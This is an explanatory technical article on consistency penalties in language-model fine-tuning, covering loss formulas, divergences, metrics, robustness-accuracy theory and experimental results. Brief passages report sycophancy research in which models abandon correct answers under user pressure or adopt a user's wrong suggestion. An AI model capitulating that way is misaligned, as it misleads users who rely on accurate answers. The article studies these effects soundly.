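# Consistency penalties in fine-tuning language models, and what they cost in task accuracy

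## What a consistency penalty is and how it enters the fine-tuning loss

A consistency penalty is an extra term in the loss function that developers minimise when they fine-tune a language model, that is, when they train a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples. The term grows as the model's outputs differ more across prompts that should get the same answer, such as two paraphrases of a question, or a question with and without an irrelevant remark in front of it. Minimising the term makes the model less sensitive to wording. The effect on the share of questions the model answers correctly is less obvious, because the model can give the same wrong answer to both prompts.

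Very small changes of wording can change a model's answer. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) describes a multiple-choice question about speed at depth, with "They slow down" as the right option and "They speed up" as a wrong one. When these were reworded as "Their speed decreases" and "Their speed increases", the model switched to the wrong option, with nearly equal scores of −8.2 and −8.1 for the two. Across ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rewording the options turned 149 of a small model's right answers wrong and 102 of its wrong answers right. These 251 changes produced a net loss of only 1.9 percentage points in accuracy.

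### How often wording changes the answer

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on paraphrased questions from two factual and two mathematics benchmarks. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. The researchers discarded any that shared too many words with the original, and kept the rest only if both a language-model judge and a separate entailment classifier rated them as equivalent. They used deterministic decoding, which always gives the same output for the same prompt, so any change in the answer came from the wording, not chance.

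Paraphrasing the questions hardly changed average accuracy, which typically shifted by 0 to 5 points and by 7.3 at most. Verdicts on individual questions changed considerably more. For up to 23% of questions, the verdict on the original wording (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed from the majority verdict over the paraphrases. In up to 47% of paraphrase sets, the model's answers received at least two different verdicts. For Qwen-3 1.7B, a small open model, the original and majority verdicts differed on 23.1% of questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, but its majority-vote accuracy was the same as its accuracy on the original wording.

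Both headline figures need some care. The factual benchmarks grade answers as correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so for weak models most mismatches can be between a wrong answer and no answer. The same Qwen model gets about 1% of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, right under any wording, so almost none of its 21.8% mismatch on that benchmark can involve a correct answer. The 47% is sensitive to faulty paraphrases, because one is enough to put a whole set into the count. Human annotators disagreed with the equivalence filter on roughly 8% of the pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With about eight paraphrases per question and independent errors, nearly half the sets would contain a bad one. The majority-based figure is more reliable, because a single bad paraphrase seldom changes the majority. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve the GSM8K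 paraphrases, the mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama-3 8B.

In the Qwen 3 family, the mismatch rate on GSM8K fell with model size, from 17.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 4.1% at 32 billion. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's largest systems may well do better, but these results can't show whether they do. Average accuracy is not always as steady as it was here. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) reports drops of 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models on the ARC science questions, again with flips in both directions.

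Some of the variation that users notice is sampling noise, which Maiti and Chowdhury (2026) measured in *Probing Instruction Execution Stability of Large Language Models under Semantic Paraphrase*. They had eight open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters sort 4,000 news items into four categories and return the result in strict JSON. They ran each of four wordings of the instructions three times. For seven of the models, the category under the original wording usually matched the category under a paraphrase on 90 to 96% of items. Repeating the original wording gave the same category in all three runs on 88 to 98% of items, so rewording added little to the noise in category choice on this easy task. The eighth model, Olmo-3-7B, matched on only 20 to 35% of items, but its agreement was about as low (34%) when the prompt was unchanged.

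Paraphrasing changed the format of the replies far more often than the category. One paraphrase cut the share of Llama-3-8B's replies with usable JSON from 95% to 15%. Liu and Meng (2026) found something similar in five compact models in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*. When they reworded prompts that asked for a bare label or a single choice, only about 22% of the replies still contained the true label. The rest gave none of the permitted answers and were often conversational prose. Exact-match scoring marks such replies wrong, so part of the inconsistency in published figures may be a change of format.

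### The loss function

Supervised fine-tuning takes prompts with target answers and adjusts the model's parameters so as to make the targets more probable. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. For a prompt x and a target answer y made up of the tokens s₁ to s_T, the loss, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) sets it out, is the negative log-likelihood of the target tokens:

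$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(x, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}, x)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and s_{<t} for the target tokens before position t. Training minimises the average of this quantity, also called cross-entropy, over the data. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A target token that the model gives probability 1 adds nothing to the loss, one at 0.5 adds 0.693 nats, and one at 0.01 adds 4.6.

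Nothing in the formula connects one prompt with another. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that argues for consistency as a training goal in its own right, make this their central complaint: the usual objectives score each input by itself, and a model trained on them can still answer related prompts in conflicting ways. One of their remedies is to add a second term. For n related prompts x₁ to x_n that share a target y, the full objective is

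$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(x_i, y) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} D(p_i, p_j)$$

The first part is the average task loss over the related prompts. In the second part, p_i is the model's output distribution on prompt x_i, D is a divergence (a measure of how different two distributions are), and λ is the weight, which sets how much a unit of disagreement counts relative to a unit of task loss. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) uses this form, averaging the divergence over every pair of templates, which are fixed wordings into which an example's content is inserted. Pres and colleagues also describe a hard constraint, which allows only parameter settings that satisfy the consistency condition exactly. The weighted sum instead allows some disagreement to remain where removing it would raise the task loss too much.

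Most choices of D start from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it equals zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses this property to show that a consistency loss of this kind reaches its minimum only at full agreement. But KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ, which is awkward when neither prompt has priority. Symmetric KL takes the mean of the two directions, though some papers take the sum, which doubles the value. The Jensen–Shannon divergence instead compares each distribution with their midpoint, m = (p + q)/2, and equals ½KL(p‖m) + ½KL(q‖m). Unlike KL, which has no upper limit, it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.693 nats.

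In each training step, the program takes a question with a known answer and makes or looks up a second wording. It feeds the model both prompts, each followed by the target answer, and records the model's next-token probabilities at every position in the answer. From these it computes a cross-entropy for each prompt and averages the two. It then computes the divergence between the two sets of probabilities, multiplies it by λ and adds it to the average. The divergence doesn't measure how well either set matches the target. Backpropagation computes how each parameter affects the total, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters slightly to lower it. In practice, a batch holds many questions. Ten wordings of one question require ten passes through the model and give 45 pairs to compare, and the passes account for most of the extra computing.

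### A worked example

Suppose a model answering a question with two possible answers gives the correct one probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.5 under another. The cross-entropies are 0.105 and 0.693 nats, with a mean of 0.399. The midpoint distribution puts 0.7 on the correct answer, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.102. Symmetric KL is 0.439, the mean of 0.368 in one direction and 0.511 in the other. The first row of the table gives the resulting totals, and the other rows give the totals under the same objective for three models whose two outputs agree.

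| Probability of the correct answer under each wording | Total at λ = 0 (task loss only) | Total at λ = 1, Jensen–Shannon | Total at λ = 1, symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.399 | 0.501 | 0.839 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.357 | 0.357 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 2.303 | 2.303 | 2.303 |

The penalty is zero whenever the two outputs agree, both for the mostly right model in the second row and for the mostly wrong one in the last row. Only the task loss distinguishes the two models. Without the task loss, training can collapse, meaning that the model gives the same answer to every question. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports this collapse in a medical model that answers questions about images.

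The third row, where the model drops to a coin toss on both wordings, is more surprising. Under symmetric KL at λ = 1, its total (0.693) is lower than the first row's (0.839), even though the model has become worse on one wording and no better on the other. Under Jensen–Shannon at the same weight, its total is higher than the first row's.

The gradients of the two terms also conflict. If the two outputs could move independently, the task loss would raise both probabilities, while the penalty would raise the 0.5 and lower the 0.9. With Jensen–Shannon at λ = 1, the penalty's downward pull on the 0.9 is slightly stronger than the task loss's upward pull (0.061 against 0.050, as gradients on the log-odds). With symmetric KL, it is about six times as strong as the task loss's pull. The conflict is smaller in a real model because the outputs share parameters, so learning the answer under one wording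 tends to help under the other. The penalty's pull also weakens as the gap between the probabilities closes, and both terms are zero if the model gives the right answer probability 1 under every wording.

### Choices in building the penalty

A developer first needs pairs of prompts. Templates are the safest source, since a person can check each one once and reuse it for every example. Language models can write far more varied paraphrases, but some won't mean the same thing, like the pairs that annotators rejected on GSM8K. Training on such a pair does harm because the penalty pushes the model towards one answer for two different questions. Other methods pair a clean prompt with a wrapped one, which is the same request plus text that should make no difference. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives the example of a plain request for the greatest common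 divisor of 56 and 21, paired with a version in which the user proposes 14 and asks whether that is right (the correct answer is 7). The framework of Pres and colleagues is wider and also covers pairs whose answers should differ in a set way, such as a statement and its contradiction.

Methods also differ in what they compare. The crudest option is the whole answer. In one method that Africa and Mani test, the model answers the clean prompt, and supervised training then teaches it to give the same answer to the wrapped prompt. Token probabilities carry more information, because a model can give the same answer with probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.6 under another, and comparing final answers would miss the difference. But token probabilities also reflect differences in wording that don't change the meaning. A reply that opens with "Paris" and one that opens with "The capital is" can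 state the same fact, yet they differ sharply at the first token. Replies of different lengths are also hard to align token by token. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* handles this by averaging the model's distribution over all the tokens of the response before computing the divergence, which removes the effect of token order. A third group of methods compares activations, the numbers inside the network, instead of outputs.

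The choice of divergence deserves more justification than it gets. The medical study uses symmetric KL because it is zero only when the distributions match exactly and treats both directions equally, but Jensen–Shannon has both properties too. The two differ in how heavily they penalize confident disagreement. If the model gives the correct answer probability 0.99 under one wording and 0.01 under the other, symmetric KL is 4.50 nats and Jensen–Shannon is 0.637. A penalty weight of 1 with symmetric KL is therefore not comparable to a weight of 1 with Jensen–Shannon.

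Last, the developer decides whether the penalty moves both outputs or only one. In the symmetric version, it pulls each output towards the other. The developer can instead treat one output as a constant (programmers call this a stop-gradient), so that the penalty moves only the other. In the worked example, the penalty only raises the 0.5 if the 0.9 is frozen, and only lowers the 0.9 if the 0.5 is frozen. Freezing is therefore a good idea to the extent that the frozen output is the better of the two. The output for a clean prompt is probably better than the output for a wrapped version that contains a misleading hint, but there is no reason to presume that one of two ordinary paraphrases gives the better output. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* builds on a method that contrasted a clean formulation with a perturbed one, but its own templates include no clean version, so it treats them all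 alike.

### Measuring consistency, and why accuracy has to stand beside it

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which rewording changes the answer, but it means little unless you know what counts as a case. Suppose a model answers ten wordings of one question, seven with A and three with B, and the original wording is among the seven. The question has flipped if any disagreement counts as a flip, while 47% of the pairs of wordings have flipped. The mismatch rate of Faghih and colleagues compares the original answer with the majority answer, so by that measure the question has not flipped. They use "flip rate" more narrowly. For questions the model first got right, it is the share whose majority answer across paraphrases is wrong. For questions the model first got wrong, it is the share whose majority answer is right.

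Observed agreement is the probability that two randomly chosen wordings of a question get the same answer. Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, trace the formula to earlier work by Elazar and colleagues:

$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \neq j} \mathbb{1}[y_i = y_j]$$

The indicator is 1 when answers y_i and y_j are the same and 0 otherwise. If ten answers split seven to three, 7 × 6 + 3 × 2 = 48 of the 90 ordered pairs match, an agreement of 0.533. Faghih and colleagues report one minus a similar measure that allows a wording to be paired with itself. With the same answers, that measure of agreement would be 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. Exact matching is too strict for free text, so Raj and colleagues instead test whether two answers mean the same thing, using a paraphrase detector or an entailment model.

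Conditional local variance uses scores rather than answers. It is the variance of an example's score across templates, averaged over the examples that the model solves under at least one template. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a question that the model gets right under seven of ten templates has a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The metric excludes questions that the model fails under every template because their variance is zero, which would make the average misleadingly low.

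A model that replies "yes" to everything gets a perfect score on all three measures. Its flip rate is 0 and its agreement is 1. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, it gets the same questions right under every template, about half of them, so its conditional local variance is also 0. All three scores would be the same if it were right on only one question in a hundred and wrong on the rest under every template.

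Real models come close to this. On SimpleQA, Qwen-2.5 7B declined to answer 97% of the time, and its accuracy was 0.4%. Figures from Faghih and colleagues imply an agreement of 0.97 for Qwen-2.5 7B and 0.86 for GPT-4.1, which answered 38.3% of the original questions correctly. Agreement alone would therefore rank Qwen-2.5 7B above GPT-4.1, even though it answers almost nothing. Raj and colleagues concluded from an older set of models that consistency and accuracy are independent. In the Qwen 3 family, however, both tend to rise with model size, so the relation seems to depend on the models studied.

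Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, point out that a single flip rate also counts a correction and a capitulation alike. They replayed scripted user objections to eleven frontier models. On questions with a true answer, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another gave up correct answers without any written working. Training that lowers the flip rate could be removing either kind of change, and the only way to tell which is to measure accuracy before and after training. Another measure is the share of questions that the model gets right under every wording, which a model can't raise just by giving the same answer each time. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the GSM8K questions right as originally worded and 70.0% right under all wordings, though a few faulty paraphrases probably account for some of that gap.

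## What theory says about the trade-off between agreement and accuracy

We can partly work out whether a consistency penalty must reduce accuracy from the form of the loss. Training minimises T + λC, where T is the average task loss on the training data, C is the average divergence between the model's outputs on related prompts, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

### What a larger weight does to the training loss

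One would expect a larger weight to buy more agreement at the price of a higher task loss. If training finds the exact minimum, this is a theorem. No cited paper states it for consistency penalties, but the proof is short. Take a smaller weight λ₁ (zero or more) and a larger weight λ₂. Call the task losses at the two minima T₁ and T₂, and the disagreements C₁ and C₂. Under its own weight, each solution is at least as good as the other:

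$$T_1 + \lambda_1 C_1 \le T_2 + \lambda_1 C_2$$

$$T_2 + \lambda_2 C_2 \le T_1 + \lambda_2 C_1$$

Adding the two lines cancels the task losses and leaves (λ₂ − λ₁)(C₂ − C₁) ≤ 0. Since λ₂ is larger than λ₁, C₂ can't exceed C₁, so raising the weight never increases disagreement. The first line then gives T₁ ≤ T₂ + λ₁(C₂ − C₁) ≤ T₂, so raising the weight never lowers the task loss.

The proof holds for any divergence and any shape of loss, but it assumes exact minima. Fine-tuning usually stops short of them, so a run with a larger λ can still end with a lower training loss.

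The result also concerns training loss, not accuracy on held-out questions. Even on the training data, accuracy can improve while the loss gets worse. Suppose a model gives the correct one of two answers probability 0.9 under one wording and 0.45 under another. It is right on one wording, and its average task loss is 0.452 nats. If the penalty moves both probabilities to 0.6, the task loss rises to 0.511, but the model is now right on both. The penalty may also reduce overfitting, which can lower the loss on new questions.

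### What forced agreement costs

Suppose two prompts have true answer distributions r₁ and r₂, which give the probability that each answer is the right one. If the model outputs p on the first prompt, its expected cross-entropy is the entropy of r₁, which no model can avoid, plus KL(r₁‖p). A model with separate outputs for the two prompts can match both distributions and pay nothing extra. If both outputs must equal a single distribution q, the average extra cost is

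$$\tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(r_1\|q) + \tfrac12 \mathrm{KL}(r_2\|q) = \mathrm{JS}(r_1, r_2) + \mathrm{KL}(m\|q), \qquad m = \tfrac12(r_1 + r_2)$$

The best choice of q is the midpoint m, which leaves the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two true distributions. In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) prove this identity for any number of distributions and use it to explain why an earlier label-free method pulls every output towards the average. None of the cited papers uses it to quantify the loss caused by requiring agreement.

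If the true probabilities of "yes" for two prompts are 0.9 and 0.6, the best shared output is 0.75, which raises the average log loss by 0.063 nats. Accuracy doesn't change, because "yes" is the better answer to both prompts. If the true probabilities are 0.9 and 0.3, the loss rises by 0.205 nats, and the best expected accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, because the model must give both prompts the same answer when "yes" is better for the first and "no" for the second. Exact paraphrases have the same true distribution, so making their outputs agree doesn't raise the loss.

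So if all the paraphrases are exact and the model is flexible enough to match the true distributions, the same solution minimises both T and C at every λ. Any trade-off must arise because one of these conditions fails, or because of the data or the training procedure.

Imperfect paraphrases are the most obvious source of the trade-off, though a small share of them has a limited effect. Forcing agreement on a pair can raise its log loss by at most ln 2 and can at most halve the best achievable accuracy. Annotators disputed roughly 8% of GSM8K pairs. Even if every disputed pair had two different answers, forced agreement would raise average log loss by at most 0.055 nats and lower average accuracy by at most 4 points.

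Even when two wordings mean exactly the same thing, limited capacity can create a trade-off. Suppose no setting of the parameters gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5 under one wording, perhaps because that wording is in a language the model handles poorly. The task loss alone would push the correct answer's probability under the other wording towards 1. With a consistency penalty at λ = 1, the combined loss is lowest when that probability is about 0.87 for Jensen–Shannon or about 0.67 for symmetric KL. The model still picks the right answer under the other wording, but with less confidence.

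With finite data, a model can learn to agree with itself on the training prompts in ways that harm its answers elsewhere. A large penalty can also dominate the early gradients and lead the model to a poor solution when a better one exists. Pres and colleagues favour consistency training but acknowledge that it may hurt on tasks where sensitivity to context is useful. They call it an open empirical question when the training helps and when it makes a model too rigid.

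### Ordinary training on several wordings already favours agreement

A developer can train on several wordings of each question without adding any penalty, and the task loss will still push the outputs together. Let p₁ to p_n be the probabilities of the correct answer under n wordings, and let p̄ be their mean. Then

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_i \;=\; -\log \bar p \;+\; \Big(\log \bar p - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \log p_i\Big)$$

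The left side is the ordinary cross-entropy, averaged over wordings. The first term on the right is the loss of the averaged prediction. The bracket is never negative, because the logarithm of a mean is at least the mean of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), and it is zero only when all the probabilities are equal. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the equation gives 0.399 = 0.357 + 0.043, with rounding. The bracket can be read as a consistency penalty already included in the task loss at a fixed weight of 1, though no cited paper interprets it this way.

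This built-in pressure differs from an explicit penalty in two ways. First, on the log-odds scale, the task loss pushes the 0.5 up five times as hard as the 0.9, so it closes the gap by raising the lower probability faster, whereas a symmetric penalty also pulls the 0.9 down. Second, the bracket depends only on the probability of the correct answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer probability 0.4 under both wordings, but puts the remaining 0.6 on wrong answer B under the first and on wrong answer C under the second. The bracket is zero, but the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.416 nats. An explicit penalty therefore also encourages agreement between wrong answers, which is of doubtful value.

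Training on the paraphrases creates some consistency pressure even at λ = 0. Any difference between a penalised run and one trained only on the original wordings therefore combines the effects of the penalty and the extra wordings.

### Constant answers make the penalty zero

A model that gives the same output distribution for every prompt has C = 0, however often it is wrong. Pres and colleagues warn of a milder form of this, in which a model becomes so cautious that it never contradicts itself. They suggest adding a term that limits drift from the pretrained model, as an alternative to training jointly with the task loss.

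Including the task loss T in the objective limits how high T can be at the exact minimum, though no cited paper states this bound. On a balanced set of yes/no questions, a constant fifty-fifty output has a task loss of 0.693 nats and no disagreement C, so the minimum of T + λC can't be higher than 0.693. At that minimum, T is therefore at most 0.693 for any weight λ, and C is at most 0.693/λ, or 0.069 at λ = 10. Without the task loss, every constant answer ties for the minimum, and there is no such limit on T.

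### The dispute over image classifiers

The best-known theory of this trade-off comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker alters very slightly to make a classifier fail. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a training method whose loss has the same two parts as a loss with a consistency penalty. One part is the task loss on the original image. The other measures how much the classifier's output changes under the most damaging alteration within a fixed distance ε of that image.

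Their analysis starts from an exact decomposition. Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Robust error is the share of inputs on which some alteration within ε produces a wrong answer. The difference between them is boundary error, the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the line where its answer changes. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, and a classifier that takes the sign of a score f, they prove that

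$$\mathcal R_{\text{rob}}(f) - \mathcal R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\le\; \psi^{-1}\big(\mathcal R_\phi(f) - \mathcal R^*_\phi\big) + \mathbb E \max_{X'} \phi\big(\lambda f(X) f(X')\big)$$

Here φ is a smooth or piecewise-linear stand-in for the error count, R_φ is its average over the data, and ψ⁻¹ converts an excess in that average into an excess in errors. A star marks the lowest achievable value, and X′ ranges over the permitted alterations of X. Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ where the formula has λ. The bound holds for any data distribution and any measurable f, provided that φ is non-negative, at least 1 at zero, and calibrated, meaning that minimising it leads to the best possible classifier. A companion theorem shows that if φ also falls to zero for large scores, the bound is almost exactly tight for some distribution and some classifier.

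The claim that a trade-off is unavoidable rests on a toy example, not on either theorem. Inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because an attacker can always push an input into a neighbouring strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a natural and a robust error of 50% each. This constant answer is the most robust, and the TRADES solution tends towards it as the penalty weight grows. But pushing an input into a neighbouring strip changes its true label. The equivalent for prompts is a set of bad paraphrases with opposite answers, where forcing agreement adds the full ln 2 to the loss.

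In experiments, Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on two image datasets, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

| Weight on the penalty | CIFAR-10, unaltered images | CIFAR-10, under attack | MNIST, unaltered images | MNIST, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

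On CIFAR-10, raising the penalty weight from 0.1 to 1 increased robustness by 18 points and lowered accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 increased robustness by only 6 more points and lowered accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, accuracy fell very little.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue in reply that the trade-off is not inherent. They call data r-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least 2r apart, and they prove that for such data there is always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust to alterations of size r. Their proof constructs one that assigns each input to the nearest class. An example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. Moving it by r changes each distance by at most r, so its own class is still the nearest, or at worst tied.

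They then measured the gaps between classes in real datasets. The closest pair of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes was 0.212 apart, while attacks typically alter an image by 0.031. The classes in the other three datasets were also separated, apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images.

Their experiments suggest that the robust classifier loses accuracy mostly because it generalises much worse, since it fits its training data almost as well as an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, TRADES at a weight of 6 reached 98.9% accuracy on the training images and 84.5% on test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for ordinary training. Adding dropout, a standard technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the loss. With TRADES at a weight of 3 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, dropout raised test accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy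 under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. The result without dropout was therefore not the best available compromise. Ordinary training with dropout was still more accurate on test images, at 96.7%.

Training may not find a good classifier even when one provably exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of problems for which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning a robust classifier takes more data than learning a perfectly accurate linear one. This weakens the separation argument in practice, though the problems were specially constructed and so don't show how common such cases are.

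The decomposition carries over to language models if "within ε" becomes "in the set of permitted rewordings". The separation theorem is harder to transfer because it needs a distance under which small changes preserve the answer, and inserting "not" can reverse the answer while changing very little text. The theorem is unnecessary for exact paraphrases, which by definition have the same correct answer, so a function can be both consistent and accurate on them. TRADES trains against the worst alteration it can find, whereas most consistency penalties compare a few ordinary wordings. These penalties are a weaker constraint, so I expect them to reduce accuracy less than the CIFAR-10 figures suggest.

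### Why correct paraphrases can still raise the error

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how finite data alone can produce a trade-off. They study linear regression without noise and with more parameters than examples, so many parameter settings fit the data perfectly. They assume that training picks the one with the smallest norm (the smallest sum of squared parameters). Every altered example keeps its correct label, and the true model is perfectly accurate and robust.

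Their three-dimensional example, with numbers filled in, has true parameters (1, 0, 1) and a single training input, (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. The smallest parameter vector that fits is (0, 0, 1), which is wrong only in the first parameter. If we add the input (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1, the smallest vector that fits both is (½, ½, 1). The error in the first parameter has halved, but the second parameter, which was right, is now wrong by ½. If the second feature varies five times as much as the first in the population (variances of 5 and 1), the expected squared error rises from 1 to 1.5. A penalty that forces equal outputs on the two inputs gives the same solution and therefore the same increase in error.

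Raghunathan and colleagues also give conditions under which this can't happen. One is that the original and altered examples together span every direction of the input space, so that only one solution fits the data and none has to be chosen by its norm. On CIFAR-10, they found that the accuracy gap between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, as expected if the gap comes from having finite data. Their remedy, robust self-training, uses unlabelled inputs to keep the robust model's predictions close to those of an ordinarily trained one. They prove that it doesn't raise the error on unaltered inputs in noiseless linear regression.

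Fine-tuning a language model also involves far more parameters than examples, so the warning is relevant. But fine-tuning starts from pretrained weights and doesn't search for the smallest-norm solution, so we can't infer from the theorem how large the effect is, or even its direction in a given case.

### When the penalty helps a model learn from less data

The theorem most favourable to consistency penalties comes from *Sample Efficiency of Data Augmentation Consistency Regularization* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2022), which compares two ways of using the same altered copies of the training examples. Plain augmentation adds the copies to the training set with the original labels. The consistency method fits labels on the originals only, and penalises the model for treating an original and its copies differently.

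In linear regression with N examples, d input dimensions and label noise of variance σ², suppose the alterations disturb d_aug dimensions that have no bearing on the label. The expected excess error is then

$$\frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}})\,\sigma^2}{N} \ \text{ with consistency}, \qquad \frac{(d - d_{\text{aug}} + d')\,\sigma^2}{N} \ \text{ with plain augmentation},$$

where d′ lies between 0 and d_aug. Enforcing consistency removes the disturbed dimensions from the problem, so the model can't use them to fit noise. Plain augmentation removes them only partly, and d′ measures what is left. With 30 dimensions, 25 of them disturbed, 50 examples and a noise variance of 1, the excess error is 0.1 with consistency and between 0.1 and 0.6 without.

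The theorem assumes that the alterations never change the label, that the true function is linear, that the penalty's weight is effectively infinite, and that the data determine a unique solution. It measures error only on the training inputs and their altered copies, not on new inputs. Language models are not linear, their paraphrases are sometimes wrong, and their fine-tuning data don't determine a unique solution. The theorem is consistent with the warning from Raghunathan and colleagues because data that determine a unique solution span every direction, which is one of their safe conditions. The gain is proportional to the label noise, so it should be small on questions with unambiguous answers. Yang, Dong and colleagues extend the analysis to two-layer networks and deep classifiers, but for these they compare upper bounds on the error, which is weaker evidence than comparing the errors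 themselves.

A second theorem covers alterations that do change the label. Plain augmentation then trains on wrong labels, and its error doesn't vanish however much data there is. The consistency method's error does vanish with the best finite penalty weight, because the method takes labels only from the originals. Many language-model penalties lack this protection. The objective in the previous section averages the task loss over all the wordings, so a bad paraphrase trains the model on a wrong label and also trains it to give the same answer where the answers should differ.

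Yang, Dong and colleagues tested the comparison on 10,000 labelled images from CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. Test accuracy was 62.8% at λ = 0, 68.6% at 1, 70.6% at 5, 70.5% at 10 and 68.7% at 20. The rise of nearly 8 points from λ = 0 to λ = 5 overstates the penalty's benefit, because the λ = 0 run used no altered images. Plain augmentation reached 69.4%, so the penalty added about 1.2 points.

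The benefit also depended on the quality of the alterations. With one random transformation per image, the penalty at λ = 10 gave accuracy 2.1 points higher than plain augmentation, but accuracy was 0.7 points lower with ten in succession, which often made the image hard to recognise. Yang, Dong and colleagues attribute the loss to enforcing agreement between images whose labels no longer matched. Their theorem assumes the best weight for each level of damage, but they kept the weight at 10 in this comparison.

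## Experiments that add the penalty to fine-tuning on labelled data

Theorems about simple models show that agreement between exact paraphrases need not reduce accuracy, but only experiments can establish whether this holds for language models. A good experiment measures accuracy on both ordinary and reworded prompts. It also includes a zero-weight control, a training run with the same prompts, batches and settings but with the consistency penalty switched off, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the extra wordings.

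### Early consistency losses, 2016 to 2021

Consistency losses became popular in image recognition as a way to learn from unlabelled images. In *Temporal Ensembling for Semi-Supervised Learning*, Laine and Aila (2016) ran each image through a network twice, with different random distortions and dropout, and penalised the difference between the two outputs. With this and a related method, they lowered the best published error rate on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels from 18.6% to 12.2%. Xie and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to text in *Unsupervised Data Augmentation for Consistency Training*. They penalised differences between the output on an unlabelled text and the output on a reworded copy, made by translating the text into another language and back. With 20 labelled film reviews, they reached an error rate of 4.2% on IMDb, slightly lower than that of the best earlier model trained on 25,000.

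Other researchers then added the penalty to the fine-tuning of pretrained language models. Jiang and colleagues' SMART (2020), which resembles TRADES, penalizes differences between the model's output on a text and its output after a small change to the text's numerical representation, chosen to alter the output as much as possible. It raised accuracy by about one point on MNLI, a benchmark for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In *R-Drop* (2021), Liang, Wu and colleagues penalized differences between the outputs of two passes over the same text that differ only in their dropout, which raised scores by about one point on average across a collection of language tasks. Zheng and colleagues' xTune (2021) penalizes differences between the outputs on a text and on an altered copy, such as a machine translation, and it improved transfer from English to other languages.

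Elazar and colleagues (2021) built ParaRel, a set of fill-in-the-blank facts, each in many wordings. They trained the small model BERT to give similar probabilities to the candidate answers under two wordings of the same fact. Agreement between wordings rose by about five points and accuracy by one or two.

These researchers all tested their own methods and measured accuracy on ordinary inputs. SMART and R-Drop compare fine-tuning with the penalty to ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled examples, which is close to a control with the penalty weight set to zero. The two semi-supervised results combine the effect of the penalty with that of the extra data.

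### Penalties on the model's outputs

In *Prompt Perturbation Consistency Learning for Robust Language Models*, Qiang, Nandi and colleagues (2024) applied the penalty to two voice-assistant tasks, intent classification and slot filling. Given a request such as "wake me up at five am this week", intent classification picks the action, here setting an alarm. Slot filling labels each word, so that "five am" is marked as the time and "this week" as the date. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write out both the intent and the labels.

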